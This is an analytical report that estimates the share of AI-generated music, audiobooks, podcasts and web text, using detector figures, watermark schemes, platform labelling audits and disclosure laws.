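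Sampling shows with equal probability would give an unstable estimate of the number of episodes. If there were 500,000 active shows, a sample of 2,000 would contain one or two from Daily News Network on average, and the estimate would change sharply depending on whether the sample contained none or three. It would be better to select each show with probability proportional to the number of episodes it published that week, which is roughly the change in its episode count between two weekly files. Feeds that delete old episodes as they add new ones would need separate checks.

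Measuring listening would require data that the file doesn't contain. In May, Jones asked the maker of Podverse, a podcast app, for a list of shows with more than about five followers. A sample from that list would at least cover shows that somebody has chosen to follow, but it would reflect only the users of one small app.

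## Counts of AI-made music and audiobooks

Music has better data than podcasting because one streaming service, Deezer, runs a detector on the audio of the tracks it receives and publishes the results. It counts only tracks made entirely with an AI generator such as Suno or Udio, so a song that a person wrote with some help from AI doesn't normally count.

### Deezer's upload figures

Deezer (2025) announced the detector in January 2025, when it was finding about 10,000 AI tracks a day. The table shows what the company has reported since. The last column is calculated from the other two.

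| Reported in | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| July 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | |

The number of non-AI tracks uploaded has barely changed, apart from a dip in September 2025 that may only reflect rounding. AI's share grew because AI tracks were added to the usual uploads. Most of the growth is recent. Deezer reported 20,000 AI tracks a day in April 2025 and 50,000 in November 2025.

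Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives 90,000 AI tracks a day as the average for June and 50 percent as a peak, but The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported 50 percent as the share for the whole month. If about 95,000 other tracks still arrived each day, the average share for June was about 49 percent. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) gave the same two figures in October, so either uploads had levelled off or Deezer hadn't updated the figures.

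Deezer's running total is higher than its daily figures imply. Deezer (2026) said it had tagged over 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and by the end of August 2026 the total was over 42 million. That is an increase of 28.6 million tracks in eight months, or about 118,000 a day, well above even the June average. The total may include older tracks that Deezer scanned later, or tracks that an earlier version of the detector missed. Deezer also labels whole albums, so the total may include human-made tracks on labelled albums. If missed tracks explain much of the gap, the daily figures were too low when Deezer published them.

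### How the detector works

Most music generators first produce a compressed version of a song, which a second network, the decoder, expands into sound. Many decoders do this with *deconvolution* layers, which insert zeros between the values of a signal and then blend neighbouring values. The zeros make the signal's frequency spectrum repeat at regular intervals. The spectrum usually has a tall peak at zero frequency, so each repetition leaves a small extra peak higher up. For example, a layer that makes the signal eight times longer leaves peaks at five frequencies, including zero, and the next layer repeats those peaks too.

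Deezer's 2025 paper *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* proves that the positions of these peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it was trained on. The paper's detector averages a track's spectrum over time, subtracts a smooth baseline to isolate the peaks, and feeds the result into a simple classifier. It was over 99 percent accurate in several of the paper's tests.

This published method is only one part of Deezer's system. According to the notes to its code, *AI-Music Detection* (Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues, 2025), the full system's results can differ significantly. Deezer says the full system misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With those error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would raise the April 2026 figure from 44 to 44.1 percent.

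### Unseen generators and altered audio

Deezer says its system detects music from Suno, Udio and Riffusion, among others, and that it can add similar generators once it has examples of their output. Deezer also says the system has become better at detecting music from generators it has no examples from, but gives no error rate for such music.

*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) describes an earlier Deezer detector that was 99.8 percent accurate on decoders it had been trained on. When it was trained on one family of decoders and tested on another, it usually detected almost nothing, because it classified a track as human-made unless it found traces like those in its training data.

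*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) independently evaluated Deezer's published method by training it on nine generators at a time and testing it on the tenth.

| Generator left out of training | AI tracks missed |
| --- | --- |
| Suno | 1.7% |
| MusicGen | 3.4% |
| Udio | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 97.3% |

When trained on tracks from all ten generators, the detector missed 2.8 percent of AI-made tracks overall but 15.6 percent of those made by Google's Lyria RealTime. Deezer's count is therefore probably most reliable for popular generators that the company has had time to study, and it could miss most of a new generator's output.

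Simple changes to a track can also keep detectors from identifying it as AI-made. When Liu and colleagues shifted the pitch of AI tracks by one or two semitones and changed their speed by 10 percent, Deezer's published method missed 93.6 percent of them. Converting the tracks to ordinary MP3 files raised its miss rate to only 12.3 percent. Changing the speed moves every peak to a new frequency, so the peaks no longer fall where the classifier checks for them. Some people speed up songs for reasons other than avoiding detection, since sped-up songs are a genre of their own and are common on TikTok.

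Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. They plotted the spectrum on a logarithmic frequency scale, where a change of speed shifts the whole pattern of peaks without changing its shape, and their detector looks for the pattern at every position. On Suno v5 tracks played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed, its F1 score was 0.986, compared with 0.675 for the older method after the same training. The new method still needs retraining for each new generator. Two of the team work at Deezer, but that doesn't mean the company's system uses the method.

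False positives would inflate the count. In tests by Afchar and colleagues, the detector still classified at least 99 percent of human music correctly after every alteration, but Liu and colleagues found that the published method wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of human tracks uploaded to an archive before 2010. At that rate, Deezer would flag about 5,000 human tracks a day, equal to half of its count in January 2025 but about 7 percent of its count in April 2026.

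The detector's real false-positive rate is probably much lower than 5.6 percent. In October 2026 Deezer scanned the playlists of more than 53,000 new subscribers who had come from other services, and found no AI tracks for about 43 percent of them. If each person had brought 100 human-made tracks and the detector had wrongly flagged 5.6 percent at random, almost everyone would have had at least one flagged track.

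The recent upload figures are therefore best read as minimums for fully AI-generated music. How far they fall below the true share depends on the share of AI tracks that Deezer's system misses, which nobody outside the company has measured. The true share in April 2026 was about 49 percent if the system misses 10 percent of AI tracks, and about 59 percent if it misses 25 percent.

### Uploads compared with listening

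AI tracks make up a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) put them at about 0.5 percent of streams, and its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put them at 1 to 3 percent.

Many of these streams don't come from real listeners. Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play a track, so a fraudster can upload thousands of songs and have software play them. Deezer judged up to 70 percent of AI streams fraudulent in its September 2025 release. It later put the figure for 2025 at up to 85 percent, depending on the month, compared with 8 percent of all streams on the service.

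The table uses these upper figures to estimate how much genuine listening AI tracks receive. The April 2026 estimate assumes that the 2025 fraud rates still applied. If AI tracks receive 1 percent of all streams and 85 percent of those are fraudulent, genuine AI streams make up 0.15 percent of the total. Since 92 percent of all streams are genuine, AI tracks account for 0.16 percent of genuine streams.

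| | September 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI share of uploads | 28% | 44% |
| AI share of all streams | 0.5% | 1–3% |
| Upload share divided by stream share | 56 | 15–44 |
| AI share of genuine streams | 0.16% | 0.16–0.49% |
| Upload share divided by genuine stream share | about 170 | 90–270 |

The upload share is thus roughly 10 to 100 times the listening share. The fraud rates are monthly maximums, so the difference is probably smaller than the last two rows show. If only half of the AI streams in April 2026 were fraudulent, the final ratio would be about 27 to 81.

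Part of the gap between uploads and listening exists because uploads are all new, while listeners choose from decades of recorded music. Few new songs by unknown artists find an audience, whether or not AI made them. Deezer says that most AI tracks are never streamed, but without the same figure for new human-made tracks, we can't tell how unusual that is.

Deezer also limits listening to AI music by removing detected tracks from its automatic recommendations and keeping them out of its editors' playlists, and it credits these rules for the low share. AI music may therefore get more listening on a service that recommends it. In July 2026 Deezer also announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. Any later count of its catalogue will therefore leave out many tracks that the upload figures include.

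Most fraudulent streams appear to have gone to tracks that were not AI-generated. If AI tracks had 1 to 3 percent of all streams and 85 percent of those were fraudulent, then fraudulent streams of AI tracks made up 0.9 to 2.6 percent of all streams, compared with 8 percent for fraudulent streams of all tracks.

### AI tracks in people's playlists

The scan of new subscribers' playlists gives rare evidence of what people listen to on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of these subscribers already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey for the same release, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none.

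The 57 percent is a share of people, while the 1 to 3 percent is a share of streams. If each newcomer had 500 tracks and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, an AI share of only 0.17 percent would be enough for 57 percent of newcomers to have at least one. With 100 tracks each, the share would have to be 0.84 percent. Some people probably collect AI music while others have none, so the actual share could be higher.

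People who move to Deezer aren't a random sample of listeners. The company advertises its labels and filters for AI music, which may attract people who want to avoid it. People also don't necessarily play every track in their playlists.

Billboard, which compiles the main American music charts, uses Deezer's detector to find AI songs in them. A count of charting songs measures popularity better than a count of uploads, but it omits any AI songs the detector misses and gives a hit the same weight as a song that barely entered the chart.

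### Spotify's removals

Spotify, the largest music streaming service, announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months. In an article on streaming fraud, the law firm Venable (2026) links that period to the growth of generative AI tools but describes the tracks only as spam.

The 75 million spam tracks that Spotify removed can't be treated as a count of AI tracks. Removing 75 million tracks in a year works out to about 205,000 a day, more than the total number of tracks, human and AI, that Deezer received daily at any point in its series. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in all of 2025. The two services don't receive identical music, but such a large difference suggests that most of Spotify's spam was something other than AI music, such as duplicate uploads, or had built up over earlier years.

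A removal count doesn't measure prevalence, even if every removed track is AI-generated. It doesn't include the total number of tracks needed to calculate a share, and it leaves out AI music that the service allows. It also depends on enforcement. If Spotify doubled its moderation staff, removals could rise while the number of AI tracks people uploaded stayed the same.

### Labelled audiobooks

The best-known count of AI-narrated audiobooks is based on a narrator label used by Audible, Amazon's audiobook shop. In November 2023 Amazon began letting some self-publishing American authors turn their ebooks into audiobooks with a synthetic voice, and Audible lists the narrator of these titles as "Virtual Voice". Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that more than 40,000 titles had the label, or about 220 new ones a day since the launch. Audible also offered AI narration to publishers in 2025, so the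 present total is probably much higher.

The label should produce fewer false positives than a detector, and almost none overall, because Amazon knows which recordings its own software made. For the same reason, the count covers only those recordings. It leaves out audiobooks sold only elsewhere and recordings that someone made with another company's voice generator and submitted as human narration.

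The label also describes only the voice, so a book written by a chatbot but read by an actor doesn't get it. The count doesn't measure sales either. Authors can make these recordings very cheaply, so many may have hardly any listeners.

Researchers could estimate how many unlabelled audiobooks have synthetic narrators by running an audio detector on a random sample of them, as they could for podcasts. Audiobooks suit detectors much better than podcasts do, because most have one voice and little music. Researchers could test the detector on the labelled titles, but this would show only how well it catches Amazon's own voices.

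## Watermarks, metadata and disclosure labels

Audible can count its synthetic audiobooks accurately because Amazon, its owner, made the recordings with its own software. A watermark lets a company recognise its output after the file has left its servers, while a disclosure label depends on the honesty of whoever publishes the file. Watermarks and labels rarely identify human work as AI-generated, but a count based on either misses any AI-generated content that nobody marked.

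### Marks in sound

Most recent audio watermarks use two neural networks trained together. The first adds a very quiet signal to a recording, and the second scores a recording for that signal. During training, the developer compresses or distorts the recordings between the two steps so that the networks learn a signal that survives such changes. Some marks also carry a *payload*, a few bits that can identify the company or customer.

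A good watermark detector can find the mark without knowing where it starts in the recording. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested two open schemes with such detectors. AudioSeal's detector checks the recording one short frame at a time, and WavMark's looks for a synchronisation pattern.

Google's SynthID watermarks include an audio mark embedded in the waveform. According to PPC Land, Gemini can report that a video's soundtrack has a mark between the tenth and twentieth seconds while its pictures have none. This would help a researcher find a synthetic advertisement in a human podcast. But a human show with an AI-made theme tune will also test positive, so a count of AI episodes needs a rule for how much of an episode must carry the mark.

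### Marks in text

A text watermark works through the choice of words. SynthID's method for text is called tournament sampling:

1. The model draws several candidates for the next token, using its ordinary probabilities.
2. A secret key and the preceding few tokens give each candidate a pseudorandom 0 or 1.
3. The candidates compete in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and chance settles ties.
4. The winners go through further rounds with new numbers, and the last one left enters the text.

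Someone with the key can recompute the numbers for every token in a document. The numbers average about 0.5 in human text and more in marked text. If a single round raises the average to 0.6, about 0.3 percent of unmarked 200-token texts would reach that average by chance, compared with 10 percent of unmarked 50-token texts. More rounds give more evidence per token, but short texts remain difficult. Passages where only one next word is plausible are also difficult, because the model has nothing to choose between.

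Google compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

The mark also appears in human text that a model has revised, because the model chose some of the words. *A flag is not a verdict* (2026) quotes the help pages for Anthropic's watermark, which say that marked content "may have been processed by" the model. A count of marked texts therefore includes both AI-generated and AI-edited items.

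### Signed metadata

C2PA, an industry coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021, sets a standard for recording a file's history. The software that makes a file attaches a *manifest*, which lists the steps used to create and edit the file and includes its digital fingerprint. The software company signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the company's public certificate, and the check fails if the file or the manifest has changed.

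The manifest's signature is either valid or not, so there is no threshold to set and accidental false positives are practically impossible. But the manifest is separate from the sound or picture, so a screenshot or re-encoding usually removes it. A watermark holds much less information but can survive both.

### Who marks what

The number of companies using hidden marks has grown quickly. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found that only Google, Meta and Amazon were known to have deployed them by September 2025. The table shows the situation in late 2026 for some of the main sources of audio and text, and includes OpenAI's images for comparison.

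| Source | Mark | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google speech and music, including NotebookLM and Lyria 3.5 | SynthID in the waveform | Anyone, through Google's tools |
| Google Gemini text | SynthID in the word choice | Only Google |
| ElevenLabs speech | Named in May 2026 as a SynthID adopter | Anyone, for marks that ElevenLabs' own tool covers |
| OpenAI images | SynthID and C2PA | Anyone |
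| Anthropic text | Its own watermark, on models released since 2 August 2026 | Only Anthropic, as of August |
| Open-weight models that people run themselves | None, unless the user adds one | Depends on the user |

The NotebookLM entry comes from i-SCOOP and the Lyria entry from PPC Land. *P2Mark* (2025) explains the last row by noting that anyone who runs an open speech model controls the code and can leave out a separate marking step.

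In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Google employee told a game maker that the text had no watermark and later corrected this. Another reply confirmed that no public tool can read the watermark. PaperCheck (2026) reported in August that outside detection of Anthropic's text watermark was still in development.

Audio is easier to check for watermarks, but not at the scale a survey needs. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a checking portal that is opening to everyone and covers images, video and audio from Google and partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. Google runs the checks on its own servers, and its detection service for developers is still in private preview and handles only images, so a researcher would probably need Google's help to check 10,000 podcast episodes.

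In August 2026, Indicator tested AI providers, including ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno, and found that seven had no dedicated public detection tool. Among the companies that had one, only one company's tool recognised all the images its own generator had made.

### From marked share to true share

To turn a count of marks into a prevalence estimate, a researcher has to allow for three kinds of loss. Let o be the share of a sample in which a reader finds a mark, and p the prevalence. *Coverage* (C) is the share of AI items that carried the mark when a model produced them. *Survival* (S) is the share of those marks still intact when the researcher collects the items. *Detection* (D) is the share of intact marks that the reader finds. If the reader never fires on unmarked items,

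o = p × C × S × D

and so

p = o / (C × S × D)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a sensitivity of C × S × D and no false positives.

Suppose a reader finds marks in 4 percent of podcast episodes, survival is 0.80 and detection is 0.95.

| Coverage | C × S × D | Implied prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.114 | 35% |
| 0.30 | 0.228 | 17.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.380 | 10.5% |
| 1.00 | 0.760 | 5.3% |

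The other quantities matter less here. With coverage at 0.30, the estimate is 23 percent if survival is 0.60 and 15 percent if it is 0.95. With a sample of 10,000 episodes, sampling error would add only about 1.7 points either way. Without a figure for coverage, the 4 percent is only a lower bound.

Nobody can calculate coverage from the totals companies announce. By May 2026 Google had marked 60,000 years of audio, according to PPC Land, but that total includes recordings that people never published, and there is no matching figure for unmarked AI audio. Coverage also has to be estimated for the specific collection under study, because it might be high among hobbyists who post NotebookLM conversations and close to zero for a producer who runs an open voice model.

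Coverage, the share of AI-generated podcasts that carry a mark, changes over time. If prevalence stays at 17.5 percent and coverage rises from 0.15 to 0.30, the marked share doubles from about 2.6 to 5.3 percent, and someone who tracked only the marks would wrongly report that AI podcasts had doubled.

The formula also needs a watermark reader with almost no false positives, which not every scheme has. The reader for Perth, another audio watermark in the comparison of open schemes, flagged 4.3 percent of unmarked clips, so false positives alone could produce the 4 percent in the example.

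### Survival in ordinary use

Audio watermarks usually survive the compression that podcasts go through. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested watermarked clips compressed to low-quality MP3 and AAC. AudioSeal's detector found every mark, WavMark's found at least 96.7 percent, and neither reported a mark in an unmarked clip. Perth did worse in another comparison, where its detector found the mark in 83 percent of clips in the hardest group after MP3 compression.

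Re-encoding with a neural codec affects watermarks much less predictably. In the *Latent Audio Watermarking* tests, one mark was detectable in over 96 percent of clips after one codec and in 7 percent after another. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) also found large differences between codecs. Podcasts are usually distributed as MP3 files, so the MP3 results are more relevant to them. All these figures come from research schemes, so SynthID's audio mark may do better or worse.

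In Google's published tests of its image watermark against 30 kinds of alteration, the detector found 99.7 percent of watermarks even under the worst-case settings, with the false-positive rate set to 0.1 percent. An independent researcher has since claimed that people could weaken the watermark or forge it onto pictures that AI didn't make. Google hasn't responded, and nobody has replicated the work, but forgery would undermine the assumption of no false positives.

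Text watermarks are more fragile. PPC Land describes research from August 2025 in which SynthID's text watermark degraded substantially after paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, or copying and pasting with edits. People do all of these in ordinary writing. Estimating the amount of AI text from a count of watermarked web pages would require knowing how often watermarks survive typical editing, which would be hard to measure.

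### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, whose policies describe labelling AI content based on signatures or metadata in the file. Auditors have tested whether platforms do this by uploading AI images and videos and checking for a label.

In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, platforms labelled 169 of its 516 posts (33 percent). Its second, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten tools in September 2026.

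| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

Better labelling alone can't explain Instagram's large jump, because the two audits used different files and the second was very small. YouTube's results also varied by maker. It labelled everything from OpenAI in March, according to IPTC, but missed the OpenAI video in September.

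The four platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads in September (61 percent). Two of the 17 files had no machine-readable signal. Without those, the rate rises only to 65 percent (34 of 52), so platforms missed about a third of the uploads they could have recognised from the file. Kling, a Chinese video generator, put metadata and a visible mark in both of its files, but platforms labelled only one of the seven Kling uploads.

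Platforms also remove much of the evidence. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, except the marks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the C2PA record on an AI video. A count of C2PA records in files from social media would be close to zero, whatever the true share of AI-generated content.

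Labels are rarer on posts found in ordinary use than on test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged 500 posts by eye and found 43 deepfakes among those they had collected with keywords such as "war" and "flood". Of these 43, 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. They counted a post as AI-made only when the visual evidence was clear, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, and the true labelling rate could be lower or higher.

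Their larger set of 10,722 posts shows why labels are a poor measure of prevalence. For the same keywords, 19 percent of Instagram posts had an AI label, compared with 1 percent of posts on X. X doesn't require creators to label AI content, and it labelled half as many of the test uploads as Instagram did, so some of the difference must come from the platforms' rules and detection. The label counts can't show how much.

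### Disclosure in podcasts and music

Under Apple's *Content Requirements*, a podcaster who uses AI to generate "a material portion" of a podcast's audio must disclose this prominently in the audio and the metadata. Apple doesn't say how much is material. According to Acast's examples, a show that AI has translated into another language needs a disclosure, but AI-written captions don't.

The hosting company RSS.com draws the line elsewhere, in *AI-Generated Content in Podcasting* (2026).

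| Podcast | Apple's rule, read literally | RSS.com's guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reads a chatbot's script | No disclosure | Disclose |
| A cloned voice reads its owner's own script | Disclose | No disclosure |

Two honest podcasters could therefore make the same kind of show and label it differently. Spotify did not require labels on podcasts as of March 2026, according to the same guidance.

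Some hosting companies have started writing AI disclosures into the podcast feed, where any app or researcher can read them. RSS.com launched its version in March 2026, and Spreaker adopted it days later (Betella, *AI Disclosure in Podcasting*). It uses a general-purpose tag, podcast:txt, because the developers who maintain podcasting's open standards haven't agreed on a dedicated one. They had debated four proposals over 18 months, according to Podcasting Innovation.

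A podcaster can answer yes or no when asked if an episode is AI-generated, or leave the question unanswered, in which case the feed contains no tag. A demonstration for the Podcast Standards Project proposes counting a show as AI if any episode has a "yes", and as not AI only if every episode has a "no". One synthetic special would then mark a whole show as AI, and one old unanswered episode would leave an otherwise human show without a status, so researchers should count episodes rather than shows.

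In spring 2026 Betella told Cridland and Sethi that RSS.com and Spreaker together had about 15 percent of new episodes. If AI episodes were spread evenly across hosts and a quarter of their makers answered honestly, the tag would cover under 4 percent of AI episodes, or about 38 in every 1,000. Spreaker hosted Inception Point AI's shows in the spring, so AI episodes were probably not spread evenly and the tag could have covered more of them. The share of makers who comply is unknown because the audits of labelling covered images and videos. Disclosure is voluntary at both hosts, and Sethi said Apple doesn't police its rule.

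Allaham and Diakopoulos found no disclosure on any of the 200 flagged pages they checked, which suggests that voluntary disclosure by web publishers can be rare. If those pages were a random sample, the true disclosure rate is probably no higher than about 1.5 percent.

Music services are adding AI labels that cover different things. Apple Music requires suppliers to tag material uses of AI, and Apple told them it would show the tags to listeners later in 2026, according to 9to5Mac. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) describes Spotify's "AI Persona" badge, which applies to artist profiles that don't represent a real person. A human singer with entirely AI-made songs wouldn't get one. Sounds Profitable's *Spotify’s AI Disclosure, Acast Acquires Backyard Ventures, & More* (2026) reports that Spotify also stops recommending these artists by default, which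 gives them a reason to avoid the badge.

### Legal duties

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build generators to put machine-readable marks in their output. Article 50(4) requires people who use the generators to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, and Ropes & Gray notes that this was the only extension to Article 50. Companies don't have to mark content that was circulating before August, according to COBALT. Breaking the rules can cost 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

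The European Commission published its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). PPC Land reports that signatories must use at least two layers of marking for audio, images and video, and must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work with one another's. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that they must offer a way to check content, with results that ordinary people can understand.

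Counts of disclosure labels can miss AI-generated content because some of it is exempt from labeling. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label deepfakes, and publishers don't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore publish AI-written articles without a label.

China's Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the metadata, and they require platforms to check for the hidden labels.

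These laws should raise coverage, so the marked share of new content may rise in late 2026 and 2027 even if people publish no more AI material than before. The marked share of all existing content will lag for years, because most older AI items have no mark.

### Using marks to test detectors

Marks are most useful to a survey for checking a detector, because marked episodes are known AI items that people published, unlike the examples researchers usually make for testing.

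Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 new episodes and finds marks in 40. An audio detector flags 170 episodes, including 34 of the marked ones, and it wrongly flags 1 percent of human work, as measured on old episodes. Its sensitivity is then about 85 percent (34 of 40), and the corrected prevalence is (0.17 − 0.01) / (0.85 − 0.01), or 19 percent. With only 40 marked episodes, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 71 to 93 percent, which gives a prevalence of 17 to 23 percent. This range is far narrower than the 10.5 to 35 percent estimated from marks alone, and calculating it doesn't require a figure for coverage.

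The calculation assumes that the detector catches unmarked AI episodes as often as marked ones. Marked episodes come from a few large companies, and the voices in them may be easier or harder to detect than voices from open models. If the detector caught only 60 percent of the unmarked episodes, the same counts would imply a prevalence of about 25 percent.

A detector may also have learned to recognise the mark itself if its training data included marked speech, the problem *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) is named for. It would then do very well on marked episodes and worse on the rest, so the estimate would be too low. A researcher can test for this by making recordings with an open voice model, marking half of them, and comparing how many the detector catches in each half.

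## Why the estimates differ

Estimates of AI's share of web text range from 10 to 74 percent, even though several teams used the same archive and some used the same detector. Comparing two estimates made with mostly the same method shows how much each remaining difference matters.

### Same archive and detector, 10 and 33 percent

Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8 percent for English-only pages in August. Both teams sampled Common Crawl and ran Open Pangram, so the gap must come from how they chose and prepared the pages, set the threshold and processed the results.

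Some differences matter little. The English-only share was rising by 10.8 points a year, so a one-month gap explains about 0.9 points. Pew sampled pages with equal probability, and Visokay's team reweighted its sample to match the number of pages in the archive, so both figures describe the average page. Both also count pages that a model only edited.

Correcting for misses doesn't explain much of the difference either. Visokay's model puts the detector's sensitivity on English pages at 93 percent or more, so the detector must have flagged at least 30 percent of those pages before any correction. The Rogan-Gladen correction puts Pew's figure at 9.8 percent if the detector misses 7 percent of AI pages and 12.7 percent if it misses 28 percent.

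The minimum page length matters far more. Visokay's team kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which made up 58 percent of captures, while Pew's methodology gives no minimum. If the excluded pages contain no AI text, the English-only figure falls to about 19 percent of all captures. The team estimates that the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English captures. Pew's 10 percent is below that range, although the team writes that the range "brackets" it.

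The two teams also had different false-positive rates. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of Visokay's English-only pages from before 2022 but about 1 percent of Pew's. Part of this gap arises because Visokay's sample overrepresents well-linked sites. The detector flagged 7.9 percent of pre-2022 pages in the most-linked tier and 2.7 percent in the least-linked tier. The table adjusts Visokay's figures step by step, using the tiers' shares of pages in all languages.

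| Open Pangram on English pages | Before 2022, flagged | Mid-2026, estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues, as published | 4.5% | 32.8% |
| Weighted by each tier's share of pages | 3.2% | 32.8% (already weighted) |
| Moved back to July | not needed | 31.9% |
| Spread over all captures | 1.9% | 18.5% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, flagged | about 1% | 10% |

After these adjustments, Visokay's figures are still a little under twice Pew's in both periods. Because the ratio is about the same for old human-written pages and recent pages, it more likely comes from how the teams ran the detector than from a difference in the web.

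The estimates may differ partly because the studies used different thresholds. Pew used 0.2, but Visokay's paper doesn't state its threshold. If it was below 0.2, the detector would have flagged more lightly edited pages and more human-written ones.

The estimates may also differ because of how the text was extracted from web pages. Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which normally include menus and footers, while Visokay's team removed these with extraction software. Human-written menus might lower the AI-detection score of a page whose main text came from a chatbot.

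Pew's sample might also include bilingual pages, which contain less AI text. But the detector flagged 28.5 percent of old bilingual pages in Visokay's sample, and Pew's figure was 1 percent, so Pew probably had few bilingual pages or used a much stricter threshold.

The published methods are detailed enough to determine the effects of date, weighting and error correction, and most of the effect of minimum length, but we can't use them to separate the effect of the threshold from that of text preparation. Visokay's team plans to release its page texts with their scores, and anyone could then apply Pew's 0.2 threshold to those scores.

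### Old pages and new pages

Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10 percent of all pages but 35 percent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. The difference shows roughly how much of the sample is recent. Let r be the share of pages that are newer than ChatGPT. If the detector flags 35 percent of those and 1 percent of older pages,

0.10 = 0.35r + 0.01(1 − r)

so r is 0.09 / 0.34, or about 26 percent. Allowing for the sampling margins of both figures, between 23 and 30 percent of the sampled pages must be that recent.

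This calculation assumes that the few dated pages resemble the rest, but Bestvater and colleagues warn that they aren't a random subset. News articles and blog posts probably carry dates more often than shop pages do, and they may also contain more AI text. If only 20 percent of all recent pages had AI text, r would be about 47 percent.

The estimates also differ because they cover periods of different lengths. Graphite reported that AI wrote about half of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026, while Pew's 35 percent covers everything dated since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Graphite's share was about 36 percent one year after the release and 48 percent after two years. Its average over every month since the release is roughly 39 percent, close to Pew's figure.

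The same reasoning partly reconciles two trends that seem to conflict. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had levelled off since early 2025, while Visokay's team found that AI's share of all pages was rising faster than before. Suppose that new pages replace a fifth of the archive each year and that AI's share of those pages matches Graphite's figures for articles. AI's share of the archive would then have risen by about 5.5 points a year in 2023 and 2024 and by 6.6 points a year since, because its share of new pages was higher in the later period.

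The published rises are 4.6 and 8.1 points, so this explains only some of the acceleration. The rest may come from people rewriting old pages with AI, growth outside Graphite's category of articles, or more false positives.

### Any AI text or mostly AI text

*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) gives the highest figure. Ahrefs scored English pages that its crawler first detected in April 2025, one from each domain, and found some AI text on 74.2 percent of them. Graphite counted only articles that were mostly AI-generated, and its figure for the first quarter of that year was 49.6 percent.

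Ahrefs also sorted pages into bands by how much of their text was AI-generated, which allows a recount. Law introduces the figures for these bands as shares of the pages that mix human and AI text, but they could also be shares of all pages. The table shows the recount under both readings.

| AI share of the page's text | Bands as shares of all pages | Bands as shares of mixed pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
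| Any | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| 11% or more | 64.4% | 46.9% |
| 41% or more | 38.5% | 28.3% |
| 71% or more | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On a definition close to Graphite's, Ahrefs' figure would be 28 to 39 percent, so the difference in definition more than explains the gap. Graphite also kept only dated articles, whereas Ahrefs included every kind of page, and a page that is new to a crawler may be years old.

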